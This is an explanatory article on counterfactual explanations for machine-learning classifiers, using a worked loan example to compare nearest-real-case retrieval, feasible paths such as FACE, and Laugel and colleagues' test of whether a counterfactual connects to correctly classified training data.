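# Grounding counterfactual explanations in training data: nearest real cases and feasible paths

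## What a counterfactual explanation is, and four ways to tie one to data

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to produce another output. Most examples concern decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought this kind of explanation into machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their opening example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 a year and would have been approved with £45,000. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the model's inner workings, so a layperson can follow it even when the model has millions of parameters.

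The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held, as Freiesleben recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Machine learning researchers adopted the phrase "closest possible world". A distance measure can define "closest", but "possible" is harder to define, and many methods leave it open. They invent an altered input, which may describe a person who could not exist. One remedy is to tie the counterfactual to the model's training data. There are at least four ways to do this, and they can give four different answers for the same applicant.

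### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classes here are "accept" and "refuse", and the input has two features, annual income in units of $10,000 and years in the current job. Each applicant is a point in a two-dimensional feature space, and the decision boundary is the line where the predicted class changes. The applicant x = (3, 1) earns $30,000, has held her job for one year, and is refused.

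The training data hold four real records with known outcomes. The model correctly refuses r1 = (3, 2) and r2 = (4, 3) and correctly accepts C = (6, 1) and D = (5, 4). It accepts anyone who earns more than $45,000, whatever their time in the job, and refuses everyone else, except in a tiny pocket, a disc of radius 0.1 around the point e = (3.5, 1), where it also accepts. The pocket is an accident of training and contains no records. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, found pockets of this kind in trained classifiers, including one that was 98% accurate on held-out data.

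The points e, C and D are all counterfactuals for x, since the model accepts each of them. Proximity, the distance from the original input, favours e, which is 0.5 away in Euclidean distance, while C is 3 away and D is √13, or about 3.61. Sparsity measures how few features change. Points e and C change only the income, while D changes both features. Some papers count the changed features, as *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) does, and others use the share of all features that changed, as Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues do in *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good only if it changes one or two features, because people learn unfamiliar categories more easily from single-feature changes. They concede that nobody had tested this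 specifically for explanations of AI.

Density is how closely packed the data are around a point. Four records are too few to estimate it, but C is clearly isolated. Its nearest other record is 2.83 away, while r1, r2 and D each have a neighbour within 1.42. Plausibility is how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, and researchers can measure it only through proxies such as density. Keane and Smyth use the word for two different problems. The point may not be a valid case in the domain, or the change may be one that a person could hardly make, such as a raise to $1 million. The second problem is better treated separately, as a question of feasibility, because even an ordinary record can be out of reach for a given applicant.

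### The objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

Developers train a classifier by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights w until its errors are small. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here f_w(x′) is the model's output for the altered input and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term is a prediction loss, which is zero when the model outputs y′. The other term is the distance from the original input to x′, and λ balances the two. In practice, the search solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points because a single run may settle in a poor local minimum.

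For the distance they recommend a weighted sum of absolute differences:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of the feature's values from their median. Dividing by it gives a change of a given size less weight in a feature that varies more. Using a sum of absolute differences also tends to keep the explanation sparse, leaving most features unchanged.

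In the loan example, both features have a MAD of exactly 1 over the four records, so both weights are 1. Let the model output 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, with y′ = 1. The loss is then λ at x, 0.5 at e, 1.6 just over the main boundary at (4.6, 1), 3 at C and 5 at D. For any λ above 0.5, e has the lowest loss of these points. (The exact minimum is at the near edge of the pocket, slightly closer to x.) A gradient search from random starts might well miss such a small pocket, but then the applicant avoids a strange answer only because the search failed to find the minimum.

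This happens because no term in the formula grows when x′ moves into a region with no training records. The records affect the formula only through the trained model and through the MAD weights, which describe one feature at a time. Limiting each feature to the range seen in training, as Wachter and colleagues did in an experiment on diabetes risk, would not help, because an income of 3.5 and a single year in the job are both within range.

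Their own experiments on real data produced impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the race variable, which can only be 0 or 1, took values such as 0.3 and −1.0. After they forced it to 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6 and another's 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the counterfactuals changed only exam scores and race, so the impossible grade averages disappeared. This is a real improvement, but the method only penalizes some odd changes and doesn't check that the resulting student resembles any real one. In discussing images, they acknowledge that it matters at least as much that the solution comes from a possible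 world as that it is close.

Later benchmarks partly support this. Furman and colleagues report that Wachter's method gives close counterfactuals that may fall in low-density regions. But on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, it beat its one competitor on plausibility too, so minimising distance alone does not always lead to low-density regions. Freiesleben points to another hazard, which is that the same optimisation yields adversarial examples, inputs built to make a model err. These are distinguished by the model misclassifying them. If people earning $35,000 after a year in the job do not in fact repay, then e is an adversarial example, even though it looks like advice.

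### Four ties to the training data

The most direct remedy is to require that the counterfactual be a training example. The explanation is then the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training record that the model puts in the other class. For x, that record is C. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, call such a case native. It is plausible by construction, since somebody with those features existed, but it can be farther from x than necessary. Here it gives the applicant a figure of $60,000, when the model would have accepted $46,000.

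A looser tie lets the method build the counterfactual from values found in training examples. Combining D's income with the applicant's one year in the job gives (5, 1), which the model accepts and which is only 2 away, though no training record matches it. Smyth and Keane defend the restriction to real values with the example of a house-price explanation that requires 2.32 bedrooms, which no real house has. But real values can still combine into an unrealistic case. This tie excludes e only because no training record happens to have an income of 3.5. If one did, the method could combine that income with the applicant's one year and land in the pocket.

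Connection to a record is a different requirement. The counterfactual may be an invented point, but it must lie in the same connected region of its predicted class as a correctly classified training example. The point (4.6, 1) qualifies because a path runs from it to C without crossing a refusal. The pocket fails because refusals surround it. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) separates this property from closeness to data. In the example, e, which is in the pocket, is 1.12 from its nearest record, the refused r1, while (4.6, 1) is 1.4 from its nearest, C, so a score based on distance to any record would rank e higher.

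The last way to tie a counterfactual to data is through the path the applicant takes to reach it. The method looks for a chain of training examples that leads from the input to the counterfactual in short steps. If no step may exceed 1.5, x can move to r1, then r2, then D, over a total length of 3.83. C is out of reach because its nearest neighbour is 2.83 away. This contrast between C and D follows a sketch by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), whose method, *FACE*, searches for such chains through dense data. They argue for the farther point because a dense path leads to it. The result depends heavily on the step limit. At a limit of 3, x can reach C in one jump, which is shorter than any route to D.

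| Requirement on the counterfactual | Closest answer for x | Distance from x | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the model, nothing more | e = (3.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| In the same accepted region as a record | (4.6, 1), just over the boundary | 1.6 | 1 |
| Assembled from values in the records | (5, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A record itself | C = (6, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| A record at the end of a chain with steps up to 1.5 | D = (5, 4) | 3.61 direct, 3.83 by the chain | 2 |

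Surveys often blur these differences. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024), for instance, groups nearest-neighbour retrieval, case-based assembly and FACE as "endogenous", meaning made from existing data. On the loan data, their respective targets for the applicant would be $60,000, $50,000, and $50,000 plus three more years in her job.

### Two paths that are easy to confuse

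The connection requirement and the chain requirement both involve a path, and the literature describes them in similar words. But the two paths have different endpoints, and only one of them crosses the decision boundary.

A justification path runs from the counterfactual to a real example of the same predicted class without crossing the decision boundary. In the path from (4.6, 1) to C, income rises and the model predicts acceptance at every point. The path doesn't include the applicant, and nobody has to follow it. It shows that the model's prediction at the invented point is connected to a prediction that real data support. Laugel and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test.

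A feasible path starts at the applicant and ends at the counterfactual. It has to cross the boundary because the model classifies the applicant as refused and the counterfactual as accepted. The path to D crosses it halfway along the last step, from r2 to D. A feasible path is meant to roughly represent change over time, so the density of data along it matters as well as its length.

A point can therefore pass either test and fail the other. C is justified because it is itself a correctly classified record, yet no chain of short steps leads to it from x. The pocket is not justified, but it is a single step of 0.5 from the applicant, well inside the limit. A chain method avoids it only because every stop must be a record.

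### Understanding the model and advising the person

Which answer is best depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactuals three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show what they could change to get a better one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that a counterfactual can serve one of these aims and fail another. They imagine a bank's model that rejects a 65-year-old applicant, chiefly because of age. "If you were five to ten years younger" explains the refusal, but the applicant can't act on it. They could act on "If you had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more", though that hides the main reason they were refused. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find a similar conflict between giving advice and supporting a challenge,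 because the features most relevant to a challenge tend to be ones people can't change at will, such as race. They conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

For grounding, the most important distinction is between explaining the model and advising the person. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls the first a contrastive explanation, which answers why the application failed, and the second a consequential recommendation, which sets out actions that would bring a better result.

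Someone who wants to understand the bank's model learns most from (4.6, 1), which shows that income decides the outcome and roughly where the threshold lies. C suggests a threshold that is far too high. D is misleading because it suggests that time in the job matters, and outside the pocket it doesn't. A developer checking the model for faults would most want to see e, because the pocket is a fault, but on this data each of the four ties filters e out.

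As advice, e is worse than it looks. The present model would accept her at $35,000, but a raise to $37,000 would take her out the far side of the pocket into another refusal, and a retrained model might have no pocket at all. To reach C, she would have to double her income with no more time in the job. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn about almost the same case, in which a low-skilled mortgage applicant is told to double a salary that may be hard to raise without first gaining skills. D adds three years in the job, which the model does not require. She may need those years to earn $50,000, but the data don't show whether she does. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports from earlier work on recourse that a counterfactual shows people where they need to reach but not how to get there, which takes knowledge of causes. The chain to D supplies intermediate stops, but they come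 from other people's records.

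## Testing whether a counterfactual connects to a real training example

On the loan data, a plot of the two features shows that (4.6, 1) connects to the record C and that the pocket around e = (3.5, 1) connects to no record. Data with twenty features can't be plotted this way, so telling such points apart requires a test. Laugel and colleagues designed one in 2019 and measured how often counterfactuals fail it.

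They call an accident of training like the pocket an artefact, and they trace artefacts to two causes. A model may lack robustness, so that its predictions flip within a small area, or it may have to predict in an area that the training data never covered. They trained two classifiers on a two-feature version of the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the class, left a small square of one class deep inside another class's region. A support vector classifier (SVC), which draws smooth boundaries, made a questionable prediction across a distant corner with no data. Both had an accuracy of 0.78 on the test flowers, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. A classifier has to predict something everywhere, and an odd prediction in an empty corner may never matter, but it matters more when an explanation relies on it. A physician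 who asks a diagnostic tool about a patient would get an answer based on no medical case, which Laugel and colleagues consider useless and possibly dangerous.

### What counts as justified

Write f for the classifier, X for its training set and 𝒳 for the space of all possible inputs. A training example a in X justifies a counterfactual z in 𝒳 if the model classifies a correctly, gives z the same class, and a continuous path joins the two without meeting the decision boundary. In symbols, there must be a continuous function h from [0, 1] to 𝒳 with

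$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=z,\qquad f(h(t))=f(z)\ \text{ for every } t\in[0,1]$$

The path can bend freely, and the points along it don't have to be records. A counterfactual is justified if at least one training example justifies it, and unjustified otherwise.

The function h(t) = (6 − 1.4t, 1) is such a path between the record C and (4.6, 1). No such path exists for e, because refusals surround the pocket and no record lies inside it.

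The training example a can justify a counterfactual only if the model classifies a correctly. Suppose the bank had a fifth record at (3.5, 1), in the middle of the pocket. If that customer repaid, her record justifies every point in the pocket, but if she defaulted, it justifies none of them, because the model was wrong to accept her. In their earlier discussion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel and colleagues defined connectedness without this condition, so her record would have counted even if she had defaulted.

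To justify a counterfactual, Laugel and colleagues look for training examples that the model gets right "for similar reasons". Justification doesn't identify the examples that caused the model to predict as it does. Finding those would require retraining the model, a problem they set aside. Sharing a region is only weak evidence of similar reasons. In a random forest, entirely different branches of the trees may determine the class of two points in the same region.

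### Replacing the path with a chain

A continuous path has infinitely many points, so a tester who can only query the model cannot check them all. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with an ε-chain, a finite sequence of points that starts at the counterfactual and ends at the training example. Each point lies less than ε from the next, and the model must assign them all the same class. The intermediate points can be synthetic, whereas those in FACE are training examples. The smaller ε is, the closer the chain comes to a continuous path.

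With ε = 0.5, a chain from (4.6, 1) to C can stop at incomes of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8. The pocket ends at an income of 3.6 and the main accepted region starts just above 4.5, so for any ε up to 0.9 no chain can leave the pocket, and e is correctly classed as unjustified. With a larger ε, a chain can jump over the refusals in between, and e passes the test.

DBSCAN, an existing clustering algorithm, can find these chains. It has two settings, a radius ε and a number minPts. A point with at least minPts points within its radius, counting itself, is a core point, and core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. A high minPts limits clusters to dense regions. At minPts = 2, a single neighbour is enough, so two points belong to the same cluster exactly when an ε-chain of the sampled points joins them. A tester can run DBSCAN on the counterfactual, a training example and many other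 points of the counterfactual's class. If the counterfactual and the training example end up in the same cluster, the counterfactual is ε-justified.

This scheme works poorly for features with only two values. If a model codes "owns a home" as 0 or 1, a chain can switch it only by taking a step of length 1 or by passing through values such as 0.5, which don't describe any real person. Most classifiers will still return a class for these values, so the chain can be completed, but it's hard to say what the connection means.

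### Measuring the risk around an input

Before testing particular explanations, Laugel and colleagues measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are near a given input x. Their procedure, Local Risk Assessment, first finds a₀, the closest training example to x that belongs to another class and that the model classifies correctly. The distance from x to a₀ becomes the radius of a ball around x, and the search for counterfactuals starts inside that ball. This radius is a reasonable limit because a₀ is itself a justified counterfactual, being connected to itself. A method that had to search farther could return a₀ instead. For the loan applicant, a₀ is C and the radius is 3.

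The procedure then draws n points uniformly from the ball, queries the model on each, and keeps those that receive the same class as a₀. It runs DBSCAN on the kept points and a₀. The points in a₀'s cluster are justified. For the applicant, these are the sampled points with incomes above $45,000. Any points in the pocket form a separate cluster.

The pocket could still connect to a training example other than a₀, or to a₀ by a path that leaves the ball. To check, the procedure takes a₁, the next closest correctly classified example of the class, and samples the shell between the distances of a₀ and a₁. It tests whether the new points link any leftover cluster to a training example, and keeps adding shells until every leftover cluster has either joined an example or stopped growing. A cluster counts as unjustified if it stops growing without joining an example, or if it is still growing when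 the training examples run out. For the applicant, a₁ is D, which lies 3.61 away. The new shell starts 2.4 beyond the far edge of the pocket, so the pocket gains no points and the procedure labels it unjustified.

Two scores summarise the outcome. Let n_J be the number of justified points from the original ball and n_U the number of unjustified ones:

$$S_x=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_U>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_x=\frac{n_U}{n_U+n_J}$$

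S indicates whether the ball contains any unjustified point, and R is the share of the counterfactuals in the ball that are unjustified. S and R can differ greatly. In the applicant's ball, the main accepted region has an area of about 5.53 and the pocket has an area of about 0.03. With a large enough sample, S is 1, which marks her as at risk, but R is only about 0.6%.

### Choosing the sample size and ε

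The pocket fills 1/900 of the ball. A sample of 1,000 points would have about one point in the pocket on average, and about a third of such samples would have none. A sample of 10,000 would have about eleven there on average. Laugel and colleagues increase n until R stops changing. They assume that beyond some sample size, the points capture the whole shape of the boundary near x.

They then set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. One outlier can inflate this maximum, so they run the procedure several times. Every sampled point has a neighbour within about ε, but that neighbour may be on the other side of the decision boundary. In a thin strip of acceptance, a sampled point may have only refusals nearby and look isolated, even though the strip connects to a real record. A small sample can therefore produce false alarms as well as missed pockets.

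The clustering compares points in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of n and, at worst, in proportion to the number of training examples in the class. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they intend the procedure for diagnosing a model, not producing explanations on demand.

### How often the risk appears, and how often explanations fall into it

They ran the assessment on four datasets: Iris, half-moons (an artificial set of two interlocking crescents), Boston Housing, and ProPublica's data on criminal reoffending. They trained on 70% of each dataset and assessed every input in the remaining 30%, ten times each. The classifier was a random forest of 200 trees. On Boston Housing they also trained an SVC, to check that the problem was not limited to random forests.

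Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals in their ball. On Iris, S averaged 0.41 while R averaged 0.05%, so unjustified points were common but took up very little space. On the reoffending data both scores were high, at 0.81 and 26.6%. R also varied widely between inputs in the same dataset. Its standard deviation on the reoffending data was 30.8 percentage points, larger than its mean. Part of this variation comes from the procedure because, as Laugel and colleagues point out, an input far from the decision boundary gets a larger ball, which has more room for pockets.

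An explanation method may or may not return one of the unjustified points in a ball, so the Vulnerability Evaluation tests the finished explanations. It takes inputs with R above 0.25, runs an explanation method on each, and checks the resulting counterfactual with the same clustering and expanding shells. The ball is now centred on the counterfactual and extends to the nearest correctly classified example of the counterfactual's own class. The justification score J is 1 if the counterfactual joins the cluster of a training example, and 0 if no example connects to it after all the shells. For e, the ball would extend to C, 2.5 away, and J would be 0.

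Laugel and colleagues evaluated three methods. HCLS searches within a maximum distance of the input for the point most likely to belong to the other class. Growing Spheres, an earlier method from the same group, samples outward from the input to find the nearest point of another class, then undoes as many of the feature changes as it can. LORE trains a decision tree on artificial points around the input and picks the branches of the other class that need the fewest feature changes (Lesot, 2021, *Explications de données et de classifieurs*). Laugel and colleagues modified LORE to return an example instead of a rule.

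| Dataset and classifier | Mean S | Mean R | Justified, HCLS | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 0.41 | 0.05% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Half-moons, random forest | 0.37 | 7.0% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Boston Housing, random forest | 0.63 | 16.0% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Boston Housing, SVC | 0.29 | 6.1% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Reoffending, random forest | 0.81 | 26.6% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

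Laugel and colleagues stress the lowest result, from Iris, where only 63% of the counterfactuals were justified. But the reoffending data had the highest risk by both measures, and 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals on their riskiest inputs were justified. On inputs with R above 0.25, a counterfactual drawn at random from the ball would be justified less than 75% of the time. All three methods did clearly better than that on the reoffending data and Boston Housing. They may have done no better than a random draw on Iris, and the same is true of Growing Spheres on half-moons. One possible reason for the gap is that R weighs all parts of the ball equally. When there are many features, most of the ball's volume lies near its surface, far from the input, while explanation methods tend to search closer in.

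The Iris result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The dataset has 150 flowers, so a 30% test set has at most 45. If their mean risk was 0.05%, none of them could have had a risk above 25%. The figure may be a fraction in a column of percentages, but then at most one test flower would qualify. Either way, the 0.63 was probably computed from very few flowers. The evaluation also covers only high-risk inputs, so the share of unjustified explanations across all inputs is presumably smaller than the share in the table.

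Of the three methods, LORE did best, or tied for best, on every dataset. HCLS was level with Growing Spheres on two datasets and ahead on the others, though only half-moons showed a gap of more than 0.02. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS gains by seeking confident predictions, which tend to lie deeper inside a region and farther from the input. A method could then improve justification by accepting counterfactuals farther from the input. The differences are mostly too small to establish this, but *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, a follow-up from the same project, reports the same trade-off, with explanation methods able to reduce the risk by being less local. It also reports that the choice of learning algorithm heavily affects how vulnerable a model is. The Boston results are consistent with this, with an S of 0.63 for the forest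 and 0.29 for the SVC on the same data.

### Models that cannot fail the test

The risk is zero by design for some learning algorithms. Laugel and colleagues name two, logistic regression and the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, but neither guarantees a sensible explanation.

Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights w and a constant b, and accepts an input when w·x + b is above zero (or some other fixed threshold, which b can absorb). Suppose it accepts both a counterfactual z and a correctly classified training example a. Any point on the straight line between them has the form (1 − t)a + tz, with t between 0 and 1, and its score is

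$$w\cdot\bigl((1-t)a+tz\bigr)+b=(1-t)(w\cdot a+b)+t(w\cdot z+b)$$

This is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive too, and the model accepts the whole line. The same argument works for refusals. A single correctly classified example in a class therefore justifies every counterfactual in that class. If the model classifies no example of the class correctly, none of them is justified, but few people would use such a model.

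The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its regions can be scattered over many islands, so the straight-line argument fails between islands. But every island contains the training example that created it. Let a be the training example closest to z, let b be any other, and let m be a point on the straight line from z to a. Then

$$d(m,b)\ \ge\ d(z,b)-d(z,m)\ \ge\ d(z,a)-d(z,m)\ =\ d(m,a)$$

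The first step is the triangle inequality, the second holds because a is the closest training example to z, and the last holds because m lies on the line between a and z. So a remains the closest example along the whole line, and the predicted class never changes. The classifier also classifies a correctly, since the closest training example to a is a itself (unless the data contain two identical records with different labels), so every counterfactual is justified by its closest training example.

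This result is a concern for the test because a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is a textbook case of overfitting. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records a defaulter at (3.5, 1) as a good customer. The classifier creates a small, isolated acceptance region around that entry, much like the pocket. The test counts the region as justified because the classifier's prediction for the false entry matches its recorded label. The test can therefore expose a pocket that no record supports, but not one created by a bad record. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the link between connectedness and overfitting is not obvious and needs more study.

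### What a connecting path leaves open

The definition does not limit the length of the path or require any data along it. On the loan data, the point (60, 1), an income of $600,000 after one year in the job, is justified because the model accepts every point on the straight line between it and C, even though most of that line is far from any record. Lesot treats unjustified explanations and explanations outside the data distribution as separate risks, and illustrates the second with a loan applicant who is told that he should be 135 years old. If the model were a logistic regression in which age counted in an applicant's favour, that advice would also be justified.

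One record can also support a very large region. If D were removed from the loan data, C alone would justify every applicant above $45,000, at any income and any length of time in the job, although C is the most isolated of the four records. The definition requires only one correctly classified example, which need not be typical.

One fix is to score closeness to the data separately. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) turns connectedness into a yes-or-no score and pairs it with a measure of whether the counterfactual is an outlier. The measure divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class by the distance from that example to the next nearest one. A large value means that the counterfactual is much farther from the data than the data are from each other. On the loan data, (60, 1) scores about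 17, so the measure flags a point that passes the connection test. But e scores only 0.79, because C, its nearest accepted record, is so isolated that even a point 2.5 away seems close by comparison. The connection test does catch e, so using both scores is better than using either alone.

Such a repair doesn't help when an artefact touches the main region. Suppose a narrow corridor joined the pocket to the rest of the accepted area, so that the model also accepted incomes between $35,000 and $45,000 from people within two days of their first anniversary in the job. C would then justify e, even though no new customer has repaid a loan and the advice to move to e is as bad as before. A tester would probably miss such a thin corridor and still call e unjustified, but a more thorough test would find it and accept e as justified.

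Laugel and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples satisfy their definition of justification, and at the end of their paper they mention ongoing experiments that suggested this. If so, a counterfactual can pass the test even if it exploits a weakness of the model rather than reflecting something learned from data. The test rules out only weaknesses that are not connected to any correctly classified example.

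Sampling becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The pocket's radius is a thirtieth of the ball's, so with two features it fills one part in 30², or 900. With ten features, a pocket of the same relative width would fill one part in 30¹⁰, or about one in 590 trillion, and no feasible sample would find it. The chains also become less reliable because the points are farther apart. With 10,000 points, the typical distance between neighbours rises from about 1% of the ball's radius with two features to about 40% with ten, and a chain with steps that long can cross most barriers. Laugel and colleagues designed their procedure for data with few features and left high-dimensional data to later work.

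### Deep networks and connected class regions

For image classifiers, where every pixel is a feature, researchers have studied connection by building paths instead of sampling a ball. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether a deep network splits each class into many separate regions or gives it one large region. Their algorithm starts with a straight line between two images of the same predicted class. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it by the smallest change that brings it into the class, and repeats on each half. It checks each segment at sampled points.

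They applied this to CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary validation photographs that the network gave the same label. In the second, one was a validation photograph and the other was an adversarial image, altered until the network gave it the same label. In the third, the photograph was paired with random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. But the regions are not convex, so a straight line between two images in a class can leave the class, which cannot happen with logistic regression. A random mixture of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

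If each class is one connected region, a single correctly classified training photograph justifies every image the network puts in that class, including noise, so the test can reject almost nothing. The adversarial pairs also bear directly on the suspicion of Laugel and colleagues, since each altered image was connected to a real photograph with the same predicted label. The pairs don't match their definition exactly, because the photographs came from the validation set and the network may have mislabelled some. With no failures in 1,000 pairs, the true failure rate for pairs drawn in the same way is probably below about 0.3%.

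Networks newer than CaffeNet give similar results. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) studied six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers. For each of 1,000 classes per model, they joined four images with the same predicted label in a loop, using the path construction of Fawzi and colleagues. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface that stays inside the class, which should be impossible if the loop runs around a hole. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, though 61 took a further attempt in which they substituted other images of the class or reran a missing output. Justification requires only a single path within the class, so the four paths that form each loop's edges matter more here than the surface that fills it.

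Their checks have a resolution of half a grey level per pixel, and they verified labels only at sampled points, so they could have missed a very thin barrier. When they tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill loops around holes at or above that resolution. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, they filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones, whose outputs they had adjusted so that more than one class appeared. The other 643 loops remained unresolved, which does not prove that they surround holes.

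These image results may not carry over to a network that scores loan applications from a dozen features. Swaminathan and Akgün cite theoretical work that links a network's width to its ability to represent disconnected regions, so whether a network has such regions can depend on its architecture. For tree ensembles on tabular data, the pockets that Laugel and colleagues found justify running the test. For a large image classifier, a tester should expect nearly every counterfactual to pass, including those that look like noise.

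## Showing the nearest real case with the other outcome

A counterfactual can pass the connection test and still look like noise. A developer who wants to avoid invented points can instead show the applicant a real record, usually the nearest unlike neighbour.

### Choosing a distance and filtering the records

Retrieval starts with a choice of distance between records. The program discards every training record that the model puts in the applicant's own class and returns the closest one left. Some versions also discard any record that the model classifies wrongly. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, include this correctness filter, and the simplest version of their method stops once it has the record. (The other versions copy some of its values into the applicant's profile.)

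Retrieval works with any classifier because it needs only the model's predictions. It finds an answer whenever the model correctly puts at least one record in the other class. It is also fast. Brughmans and colleagues compared ten methods on 40 datasets, and with a neural network as the model, retrieval took 3.7 milliseconds per explanation on average. DiCE, which searches for several varied counterfactuals at once, took more than two minutes, though it would have been faster if they had let it use the network's gradients. However, the closest record may be far from the input. When they ranked the methods by closeness, with 1 as the best, retrieval's average rank was 5.1 and the best method's was 1.7.

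Loan records mix numbers with categories such as marital status, so the distance has to handle both. For each feature F, NICE uses

$$d_F(a,b)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } F \text{ is a category and } a=b\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } F \text{ is a category and } a\neq b\\[2pt] \dfrac{|a-b|}{\mathrm{range}(F)} & \text{if } F \text{ is a number}\end{cases}$$

and adds up the results. The range is the largest value in the training data minus the smallest, so a difference in marital status counts as much as the gap between the lowest income in the data and the highest.

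In the loan example, C = (6, 1) is the nearest case by Euclidean distance. It is 3 away from the applicant x = (3, 1), while D = (5, 4) is 3.61 away. C is also nearest by NICE's distance. Both features have a range of 3, so C is 3/3 = 1 away and D is 2/3 + 3/3, or about 1.67, away.

But Euclidean distance depends on the units. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars, C is 30 away from the applicant, while D is √(20² + 3²), or about 20.2. Retrieval now returns D, and the applicant hears that she needs three more years in her job, although nothing about her, the records or the model has changed.

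Dividing by the range removes the units but makes the result sensitive to extreme records. If the data also included a refused applicant with an income of $40,000 and 12 years in the job, the range of years in the job would rise from 3 to 11. D's distance would then fall to 2/3 + 3/11, or about 0.94, making D the nearest case. The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues recommended, is more robust. It would stay at 1 for both features, so C would remain the nearest.

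Brughmans and colleagues found that the ten methods ranked similarly under four distance measures, with correlations above 0.9. The choice of distance measure therefore matters little when comparing methods over thousands of inputs, but it can still change which record a particular applicant sees.

### From case-based reasoning to image classifiers

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which systems solve new problems by looking up similar old ones. These systems have long explained decisions by showing a past case, but usually one with the same outcome, such as an earlier customer with the same salary whom the bank also refused. Keane and Smyth found few papers in the field that seriously considered unlike neighbours, which are similar cases with a different outcome, as explanations. The exceptions, including work by Nugent and Cunningham in 2005, used them more to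 indicate how confident a prediction was, given the position of the decision boundary.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) brought retrieval to a wider audience with an open-source application that lets practitioners examine a model with little coding. For any data point, the application can show the most similar one with a different predicted class. It applies no correctness filter, and it measures distance differently from NICE. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), which documents a software package that includes the same rule, the tool divides numerical differences by the standard deviation. For the 12-year applicant in the loan data, this would also return D. When two records differ in a categorical feature, the distance for that feature is the probability that two random records share a value. If 90% of applicants rent and 10% own their home, two random applicants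 match 82% of the time, so a difference in housing counts as 0.82. If applicants are spread evenly over ten cities, a difference in city counts as only 0.1.

By 2025, researchers were using retrieval as part of other methods. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) choose the type of explanation according to why the model is uncertain. If the model has seen too little data near the input, they give no explanation. If the classes overlap there, they show the nearest record from another class, which tends to be close. Otherwise, they score each feature's importance.

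*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses the distance between an image and its counterfactuals to detect images unlike anything in the training data, which tend to lie nearer to decision boundaries. For each image, the method finds a counterfactual in every other class, averages the distances, and divides by the image's distance from the mean of the training data. It measures distances on the output of the network's second-to-last layer because working with raw pixels would be slower. On CIFAR-100, when counterfactuals were found by nearest-neighbour search, the unfamiliar image got the more anomalous score in 97% of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, compared with 83% for the best of eight existing detectors.

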